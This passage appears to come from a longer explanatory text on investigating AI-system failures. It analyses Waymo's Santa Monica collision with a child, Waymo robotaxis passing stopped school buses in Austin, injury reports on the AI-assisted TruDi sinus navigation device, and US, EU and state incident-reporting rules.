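1. They start the clock when something surprising happens, such as a car running a red light, and note how long the surprise takes to become clear. They call this the *ramp-up time*.
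2. They calculate the driver's response time as a fixed number plus a multiple of the ramp-up time. Both come from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Raising or lowering the fixed number is roughly like choosing a slower or quicker person from that group.
3. They simulate the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever result is best.
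4. If the simulated car still hits someone, they use its speed to estimate the risk of serious injury.

A child who steps out from behind a tall vehicle becomes visible very quickly, so the ramp-up time is short and the response time is close to the fixed number, which Waymo chooses. Kusano and colleagues say they set this number lower for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, so the imaginary driver reacts faster and is harder to outperform. Waymo has not said what setting produced the 14 mph figure.

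### The braking arithmetic

Anyone can check roughly what Waymo's figures imply. A car that brakes steadily obeys the formula

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is its speed when braking begins, v its speed after it has travelled a distance d, and a its deceleration. Waymo has not published the deceleration, so assume 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

Assuming a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 17 mph (7.60 metres per second) needs (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 16, or about 3.2 metres, to slow to 6 mph, and about 1.2 metres to slow to 14 mph. The hypothetical human driver therefore starts braking 2 metres closer to the girl, a distance the car covers in about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. Waymo's whole advantage over the human comes from braking that much earlier. If the real deceleration was 6 metres per second squared, the gap would be about a third of a second.

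Waymo's estimate that a human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph depends heavily on the response time it assumed. A driver who responded a tenth of a second faster would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second slower at about 16 mph. Drivers' response times vary by more than this, so human drivers could have hit her at a wide range of speeds.

The formula also shows that a car that began braking at the same point would have stopped short of her from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This threshold doesn't depend on the assumed deceleration of 8, which cancels out. From 15 mph, the car would have stopped about a foot short. The boundary between the two speed limits therefore matters to the collision as well as to whether the car was speeding. If the 15 mph zone had run another 40 feet and the car had kept to its limit, the car would probably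 have missed her.

The same arithmetic covers other combinations of speed and reaction:

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, on its own figures | 17 mph | 6 mph |
| Waymo's car, driven more slowly | 15 mph | No contact |
| Human braking 0.26 seconds later | 25 mph | Almost 25 mph |
| The same human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| The same human | 15 mph | 11 mph |
| The same human | 13 mph | 6 mph |
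| The same human | 11 mph | No contact |

In this situation, a human who drove 4 mph slower than the Waymo would have made up for the slower reaction, and one who drove 6 mph slower would have missed the girl. These figures assume that every driver was 3.2 metres from her when the Waymo began to brake. A slower car would have covered less ground before its driver or software responded, so the table slightly understates the benefit of slowing down. The table also leaves out the time that brakes take to reach full force.

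### The case for Waymo's comparison

NIEON is a demanding standard. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) calls it a driver who "simply does not exist in the human population", because real people get tired and look away. The simulated driver also gets the best of three manoeuvres, whereas a real one has to pick one in an instant. Waymo published the method more than three years before the crash, so it did not invent the standard to excuse this collision. In Waymo's simulations of a set of real fatal crashes in Arizona, NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. Waymo ran that test itself, but NIEON is a harder benchmark than the drivers who had actually crashed.

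Many real drivers would also have approached faster than 17 mph. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, and at that speed the slower-reacting human would barely have begun braking before hitting her. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The girl was probably better off encountering this car than a typical driver.

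Waymo's overall record supports this. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the company's research over more than 220 million driverless miles found 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The reduction includes crashes that a car avoided by being careful, which NIEON leaves out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published research in July 2026 that Waymo welcomed as confirming its own, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). However, IIHS researchers rely on Waymo's own reports for its mileage, and no national rule requires companies to publish theirs. An average also cannot settle whether the car was careful enough outside the school that morning. Similarly, Kusano and colleagues score Waymo's software separately on each type of conflict because a good total can hide poor results in one of them.

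### Quicker or more careful

Waymo compares its car with a human "in this same situation", which includes travelling at 17 mph past the queue. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that this leaves out the most important thing a careful and competent driver would have done, which is to slow down on seeing the school traffic, before any child stepped out. The NIEON model cannot show this because it simulates the driver's response only from the moment the child appears. Koopman also told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

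Kusano and colleagues largely accept the limit on what NIEON can show. They designed their test for emergencies that somebody else starts and leave the rest of driving to other checks. Waymo's earlier simulations of the Arizona crashes suggest how much the rest matters. In them, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. It is therefore odd for Waymo to judge the Santa Monica crash only by how fast its car reacted.

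Koopman's standard also has a weakness, because nobody has said how slow is slow enough. A survey of driver models, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as having the skill to deal with them, and warns that a model driver can be too cautious to be useful. Someone who already knows that a child ran out can always choose a speed that would have saved her. If the standard is 11 mph, even the slower-reacting human passes, and if it is 17 mph, Waymo's car does better. A fair test would fix the careful speed in advance, perhaps by measuring how fast good drivers pass that school at 8:30 on other mornings. Koopman also described a robot driver that "obliviously" keeps to the posted limit, but the speed the NTSB later published was 8 mph below it. It is still unclear whether the software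 was holding back because of the school or was accelerating out of the turn.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, found that simulated tests of self-driving cars mostly concern collision avoidance and lack a way to assess driving as a whole. Waymo (2026) moved in that direction in June 2026 by introducing ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it says can model how a competent driver avoids dangerous situations. The underlying paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), compared the model with human data in three situations. The researchers tuned it by hand on a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, then tested it unchanged on a car that fails to give way at a junction. The model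 reproduced human responses closely, but none of the three situations involved a pedestrian. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can try it on a child hidden behind an SUV.

Waymo chose a comparison that favours its car. It tests reaction speed, which gives an advantage to a computer that never looks away, and it takes the car's approach as given, although Waymo's software chose that approach. The 14 mph figure could still be right, and the arithmetic shows that it is plausible. But peer reviewers approved the method, not the numbers that Waymo put into it for this crash. To check those numbers, an outsider would need to know when the girl first became visible, when the car began to brake and how quickly Waymo assumed a human driver would respond. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios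 that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### Two open inquiries

Neither federal agency investigating the crash has reported a result. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its notice still said in September 2026 that all aspects of the crash were under investigation. Waymo and the Santa Monica police are both parties to that investigation. NHTSA opened its own inquiry on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which was about a separate inquiry into Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry but reported no outcome. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, described the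 Santa Monica inquiry as continuing.

NHTSA is asking a broader question than Waymo did. It wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB can use the school's video to check the impact speed Waymo reported without relying on Waymo's sensors. The car's log should show how fast the car was going when it left the 15 mph zone, and whether the software had planned to slow down for the queue before the girl appeared.

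## Waymo and the school buses in Austin, 2025–2026

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. The incidents were near misses, as no car hit anyone. Waymo found a cause and corrected it, but its cars then passed more buses, so the case is useful for judging how far investigators can trust a diagnosis.

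### From Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that similar events had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

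The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check its own recordings. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had never reported a Waymo. The video showed 19 violations by mid-November.

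Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers declare a defect. Waymo's software is designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path. Waymo's engineers identified this in October and installed a correction on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

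The district felt misled about when Waymo had updated its software. Its lawyers wrote on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and that five more violations had followed. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and refused. However, the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still installing the correction then. The five violations therefore show that Waymo gave its assurance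 too early, but not that the correction failed.

The later violations are harder to excuse. The school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation from Austin by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, but its transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. On 19 December a car drove past a bus as a child was preparing to cross the street to board it, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The total reached 24 by mid-January.

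The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the reported events it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported.

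### The value of near misses

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman defends the investigation against some of Waymo's supporters, who saw little need for it when nobody had been hurt. He writes that the NTSB's remit includes events without a loss, and that its public recommendations let other companies learn lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself. Near misses are also more common than injuries. Investigators in Austin could look for shared features in two dozen violations, most of them on video, while Cruise's engineers had only one dragging to study.

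But somebody has to notice a near miss. Austin's cameras recorded ones that its drivers had missed, while Atlanta's reports, according to Koopman, depended on people happening to see a car. A near miss also shows that one safeguard failed, but it doesn't test the next one. Waymo noted in its recall report that the sensors its cars use to avoid pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses, which may be why nobody was hurt. Still, a child who gets off a bus and walks around its front can step into traffic with almost no warning, and the car that struck a girl in Santa Monica that January also had working sensors.

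### The morning of 12 January

The best-documented violation happened two months after Waymo finished its correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a school bus that stopped at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way, no divider and a 35 mph limit. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo with nobody on board was coming the other way.

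1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

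Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, only the Waymo had stopped for it. In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) wrote that the passing cars "prompted" the question. That is possible, but the NTSB gave only the order of events, not what triggered the question.

### Working through the control structure

After establishing the basic facts, an analyst using Leveson's CAST method draws the control structure, examines each controller, looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, and recommends changes. The NTSB has not published enough for a complete analysis of the Austin case, but an outsider can do a partial one.

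The analyst starts with the hazard, which is a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. To prevent this, a car that has stopped for a bus must wait until the bus stops signalling. On 12 January the Waymo stopped but then started moving again while the bus was still signalling, so the analyst needs to find out what made it move.

In the control structure, the driving software controls the car's movements, based partly on the remote agent's answers. Waymo's engineers decide which questions the software sends to the agent and how it uses the answers, and its managers decide when and where the cars run. NHTSA can order recalls, while Texas writes the traffic laws. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Blad that federal law covers vehicles rather than drivers, so regulating a computer's driving falls to the states. The school district can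 report violations to the police, who fine Waymo, but it cannot take a car off the road.

For each controller, CAST asks what it knew, what it was missing, and why its action made sense at the time:

| Controller | Action | Information it had | What was missing or wrong | Why the action seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stopped, sent a question, drove on | Its sensor data and the agent's answer | The answer was wrong, and no check against the extended stop arms prevented the car from moving | The designers wanted a person to settle doubtful cases |
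| Remote agent | Answered "No" | Unknown; the NTSB has not described the agent's view | Possibly a clear view of the lights and arms | Unknown; if the view included the passing cars, they suggested that the bus was not signalling |
| Waymo's engineers and managers | Kept the cars running in school hours | A diagnosis that explained 12 citations, and successful validation of the correction | Possibly any warning that a wrong answer from an agent could have the same result | They thought they had fixed the defect and that their cars did better than human drivers |
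| School district | Asked Waymo to suspend service | Video of the violations | The reasons why the cars moved off | It had no power to order a suspension |
| NHTSA | Asked questions and continued investigating | Media reports, the district's letter, Waymo's recall report | Waymo's answers, which were not due until 20 January | It needed evidence before it could order anything |

The question the agent had to answer was badly designed because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether it was signalling. "No" could mean that the agent saw a city bus or a school bus with its lights off. The NTSB has not said whether the agent could answer "unsure", how long the agent had, or whether the agent was watching live video. A still picture could have caught flashing lights at a moment when they were dark. Nothing suggests that the agent meant harm. Investigators could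 compare the agent's other answers with those of colleagues who received similar pictures. If many agents make the same mistake, the fault is probably in the picture or the question.

Waymo's correction could not have helped on 12 January. It stopped the software from prioritising an obstructed bus over a signalling one, but that day the software had apparently accepted that there was no signalling bus to wait for.

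NHTSA had seen the possible weakness before the agent gave the wrong answer. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed. The reply was due eight days after the agent's wrong answer.

Waymo's managers based their refusal to suspend service on a comparison with human drivers that outsiders cannot check. The company's chief safety officer said its cars were better than humans around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's cars accounted for 24 in about that time. Waymo's cars were therefore worse than the average driver only if they made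 up less than about one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither side has published that proportion.

Looking at the whole system, the analyst finds that one wrong answer from an agent could release the car, with no independent check to catch the mistake. A wrong "No" may send the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a few seconds longer than necessary. The school district could see the danger most clearly but had no authority over the cars. Waymo had that authority, and was judging for itself whether its correction had worked.

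Waymo could program the car to stay stopped until its own cameras show the stop arms folding away, whatever the agent answers, and to ask a second agent if that takes unusually long. The question to the agent could be split into two, each with an "unsure" option that keeps the car where it is. These changes would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking traffic beside a bus with a broken stop arm, but that seems a minor drawback. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or routing the cars away from buses, whose positions some online apps track. He also asks whether outsiders should have a say in when a company suspends service. Waymo and the district could agree beforehand on how many violations would trigger a suspension.

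### Stopping at human error

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) appeared two days after the preliminary report. Its title is wrong because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, as the article itself states.

The headline is partly right. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered "Yes", so the mistake passes the counterfactual test. On a fault tree, though, the mistake would sit under an AND gate with software that let one answer override everything else. An employer who stops at human error will retrain or dismiss the agent, and the next agent will get the same question and perhaps the same picture. Human error also explains only one morning's incident. In the cases that Waymo's recall describes, the software itself moved the car off too early. Human error is a more comfortable explanation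 than a software fault for a company whose product is a computer driver.

### When a problem comes back

If a mistake continues after engineers try to correct it, either the correction did not remove the cause or there was more than one cause. New cases can therefore disprove a claim that the problem is solved, but somebody has to examine them to find out which explanation is right.

There were signs of a second cause in Austin before Waymo filed its recall. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, but the district had counted 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven probably had another cause. The district's videos also go back to the start of term in August, weeks before Waymo widely deployed the faulty release. The violation on 12 January happened in a different way, when the corrected software drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. An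 investigator who only counted violations would conclude that the correction had failed, although it may have worked as intended.

The violation count is a weak test of Waymo's correction over so short a period. Between 14 November and mid-January, Austin had about five and a half weeks of school, allowing for holidays. If the correction had achieved nothing, the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about eight more. If it had fully fixed the defect but left the other causes in place, the rate would have been seven violations in 12 weeks, which gives about three. The district counted five, which fits both cases about equally well. Random variation would produce five or fewer about one time in five if the true average were eight, and five or more about one time in five if it were three.

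NHTSA found that most reported events came after the correction, but this does not mean that the cars became worse. Its investigation continued for almost a year after the correction, so more events could fall in that period even if the rate had dropped. For example, 19 violations in the 12 weeks before the correction and 20 in the 35 school weeks after it would fit this finding, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60 per cent. The number of cars on the road may also have grown, which would mean more encounters with school buses. NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 2,000 in October 2025, and the recall two months later covered 3,067 vehicles, although part of the gap may be error in the estimate.

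People were also looking harder for these events by then. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to report every such event it knew about, including those that had led to no citation, and a company that has to search its records will find more. Austin's camera counts are less affected by this problem because the cameras recorded every bus before and after the correction. But the district's public count in mid-January was 19 violations before the correction and about five after, the reverse of NHTSA's pattern. Many of the events NHTSA counted must therefore have happened later, happened in other cities such as Atlanta, or come from Waymo's own records. NHTSA's summary of the query does not give the numbers.

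Waymo's claim of no citations since March deserves some weight. Austin's schools have been open for about 20 weeks since then, and at the old rate the school bus cameras alone would have caught around 30 violations, so a true zero would be very unlikely to be luck. It would not show which change had worked, though, since Waymo may have altered the software, the question put to the agents or the cars' routes. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer at the scene, so the claim is little evidence of Waymo's record in cities without cameras on their buses.

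NHTSA's December letter also asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With those counts for the months before and after the correction, investigators could calculate the number of events per encounter, a rate that does not depend on the size of the fleet or the length of the period. They could also sort the later events by mechanism, and replay the earlier ones through the corrected software to see whether the car stays stopped. That would be a stricter test than four hours in a parking lot, where a rare fault would probably not show up. The NTSB had published no probable cause by September 2026. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months from the opening of the investigation, so January 2027 at the earliest.

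## Injury reports on an AI-assisted surgical device, and the laws on reporting

In Austin, cameras on every school bus recorded Waymo's violations whether or not anyone complained. For other machines, investigators usually have only the reports that someone chose to file. The reports on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, show how hard it is to draw conclusions from such evidence.

Surgeons reach the sinuses through the nostrils, working close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it with blood. A navigation system shows them on a screen where their instruments are. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi navigation system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

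*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reprints in full a Reuters investigation of the device from February 2026. In the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and *adverse events*, meaning harm to patients. According to these reports, which nobody had confirmed, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

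Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. It added that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Most of the injury reports also allege a particular fault, but Integra is right that these allegations do not establish a cause.

### Why the count cannot settle the cause

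The FDA received about 2.7 reports a year before the change and about 25 a year after it, roughly nine times as many. Three quantities multiply together to produce such a figure:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems that someone reports

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and they or the maker became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold with no change in the device's safety. Both increases are plausible. The earlier period covers the product's first years on sale and includes 2020, when hospitals postponed much non-urgent surgery because of the pandemic. Advertising the AI may also have led surgeons to blame the software for errors they would once have considered their own, and lawsuits may have prompted people to report older events. Reuters' article could not have inflated the count, because the count ended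 before the article was published.

Injuries make a better comparison, because a stroke is harder to overlook than a misplaced dot on a screen. There was one injury before the change and at least ten after it. If the yearly number of operations and the risk in each had both stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If the risk had stayed the same but surgeons had used TruDi three times as often after the change, it would occur about a third of the time. Reuters did not give the number of operations in either period, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

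The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which describes the public collection of these reports, warns against using them to estimate event rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. People fail to report some events and describe others inaccurately, and the database does not record how often anyone uses a device. A reporter needs only to suspect that the device played a part. One report may summarise several events, and the agency sometimes receives several reports of the same event.

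Manufacturers file nearly all adverse event reports on medical devices. *Reporter's occupation and source of adverse device event reports* (2019) analysed nearly 7.8 million reports from 1997 to 2018 and found that 96.6 per cent came from the manufacturer. A company can therefore change the number of reports by changing how it handles complaints. If TruDi's new owner had a stricter complaints department, that alone would have increased reports after 2024. The manufacturer also writes most of the descriptions, and has an interest in how they read.

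The FDA received 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to reduce false alarms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with how data was displayed, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, and no outsider had repeated its review.

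Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them (about 8 per cent) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share of software problems could be lower, if the people filing reports guessed wrongly, or higher, because a nurse who sees a wrong position on a screen cannot tell whether a sensor or a program caused the error.

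Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company has to accept that something needs correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. A recall still does not show that the AI was at fault, because the defect may be in another part of the device, such as a cable.

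### Two strokes and three explanations

Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her sinus surgery in May 2023. Each sued Acclarent, alleging that TruDi's AI had contributed to a carotid artery injury. Acclarent denied the allegations, and both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its article.

Ralph had first tried to find out whether she had a case against the company. According to the appeals court opinion *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), she wanted to know whether the surgeon had been negligent, whether the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation had misread the signals or failed to pass them on, or whether the navigation device had been defective, particularly in its use of AI.

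Her evidence did not show whether the display had misled the surgeon or he had misjudged his position despite an accurate display. Her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which would fit either explanation. A representative of the monitoring company indicated that everything had seemed to be working properly, but a company facing a possible claim would be expected to say that whether or not it was true.

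One surgeon, Marc Dean, performed both operations. The injuries could be related to his technique, or to a fault in TruDi that appeared when he used it in a particular way. He may also have used the device far more often than his colleagues, and so encountered a rare fault twice. He had been a consultant for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. He had a reason to protect the device because of these fees, but he also had a reason to blame it for the strokes.

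Fernihough's suit alleges that Dean warned Acclarent of unresolved issues before it added the AI, and that the company set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. If a written copy exists, it would be valuable evidence, because he would have written it before he had any injury to explain. The accuracy figure means little unless we know what the company was measuring. Mislabeling a sinus one time in five, for example, poses a different danger from misplacing an instrument that often.

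Most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments, but the AI features Acclarent advertised label anatomy and plan routes. A navigation system also has to match the patient's head to a scan and track the instrument, and an error in either step would show the instrument in the wrong place even if no machine learning were involved. Ralph's lawyer, however, told the court that the AI helped show surgeons where they were. Investigators will have to establish which part of the system produced the position on the screen before asking whether that part was wrong.

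The answer is in records that the patients could not see. A trial judge ordered Acclarent to answer Ralph's questions and hand over documents before she sued. The appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before her deadline to sue, because she had not shown why the benefit of the order outweighed the burden on Acclarent. The court did not consider whether the device was defective. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier, and it now says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. If that is true, another company may hold the most useful records. *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a federal judge in Fort Worth urging the parties in what appears to be Fernihough's suit to settle a dispute over evidence themselves.

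An investigator with the power to demand records would ask for:

- the number of TruDi operations each month, separating those in which the surgeon used the AI features
- the software version and settings in each operation that led to a report
- the instrument positions that TruDi displayed during the operation, with scans showing where the injury was
- a rerun of the same patient's data through the software with the AI and without it
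- the device itself, or at least the results of an examination
- injury rates for the same operation with older versions of TruDi and with other navigation systems, preferably in the hands of the same surgeons

The monthly numbers and the comparison rates would show whether the change had made injuries more common, but they could not show what happened to Ralph. To find that out, the investigator needs the displayed positions and the rerun, which is the counterfactual test applied to one operation. If the software puts the instrument in the same wrong place with the AI switched off, the AI did not cause the error. The FDA's database has fields for whether the device was available for evaluation and whether the manufacturer evaluated it, so anyone can see which reports are based on an examination, though the examiner is always the manufacturer.

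### What reporting is for

A count of reports can show investigators where to look even if it cannot establish a cause. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* describes the reports as a way to monitor devices and detect potential safety issues. Opening an inquiry requires much weaker evidence than concluding one. Reports rose ninefold and several described the same kind of error, which was ample reason to examine TruDi's logs.

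The best-known system built for this purpose is in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach everyone.

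Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which runs the reporting system so that the regulator, the FAA, does not see who reported what. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for common features, publish the accounts in a searchable database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot cannot use a report to avoid punishment for deliberate harm.

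Such reports help investigators find patterns that no single witness could see. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless vehicles that it had identified "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency had documented vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares or traffic cones.

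Reports also help to check whether a correction has worked, provided they identify the software version and someone counts the opportunities for failure, as NHTSA tried to do with Waymo's school bus encounters. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although they note that other high-risk industries do this routinely.

### Which events companies must report

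Five sets of rules cover different parts of the field:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to do so if it recurred | For makers, 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | FDA | Most of the text, without trade secrets and personal details | In force |
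| US crash-reporting order | A crash with automation in use in the previous 30 seconds, if someone died, went to hospital or was hit outside a car, or an airbag opened; for driverless systems, also a tow-away or lesser property damage | 5 days; lesser driverless crashes by the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Most fields, but companies can ask to withhold the narrative | In force until April 2028 |
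| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports | Postponed in practice |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the largest general-purpose AI models | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
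| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A state oversight office | Yearly reports by that office | From 1 January 2027 |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the crash rules, and NHTSA restated its deadlines in a 2026 notice. The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025. It replaced a version that required the most serious reports within one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The new deadline is four days longer, which lets a company file a more accurate first report but also leaves more time for data to be lost to routine deletion before the regulator hears of the crash.

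The EU's reporting duty under Article 73 applies to makers of "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for those systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty will probably have little effect until then. As adopted in 2024, the act also leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle rules. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, because makers already report injuries under the EU's device regulations. Neither the Tempe crash nor Ralph's stroke would have triggered an Article 73 report for an injury.

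Article 73 would help investigators considerably because it requires a maker to tell the authorities before its own investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wanted to update its whole fleet quickly would first have to consider what evidence the update would erase. To preserve such evidence, American crash investigators rely mostly on promptly sending the manufacturer a letter.

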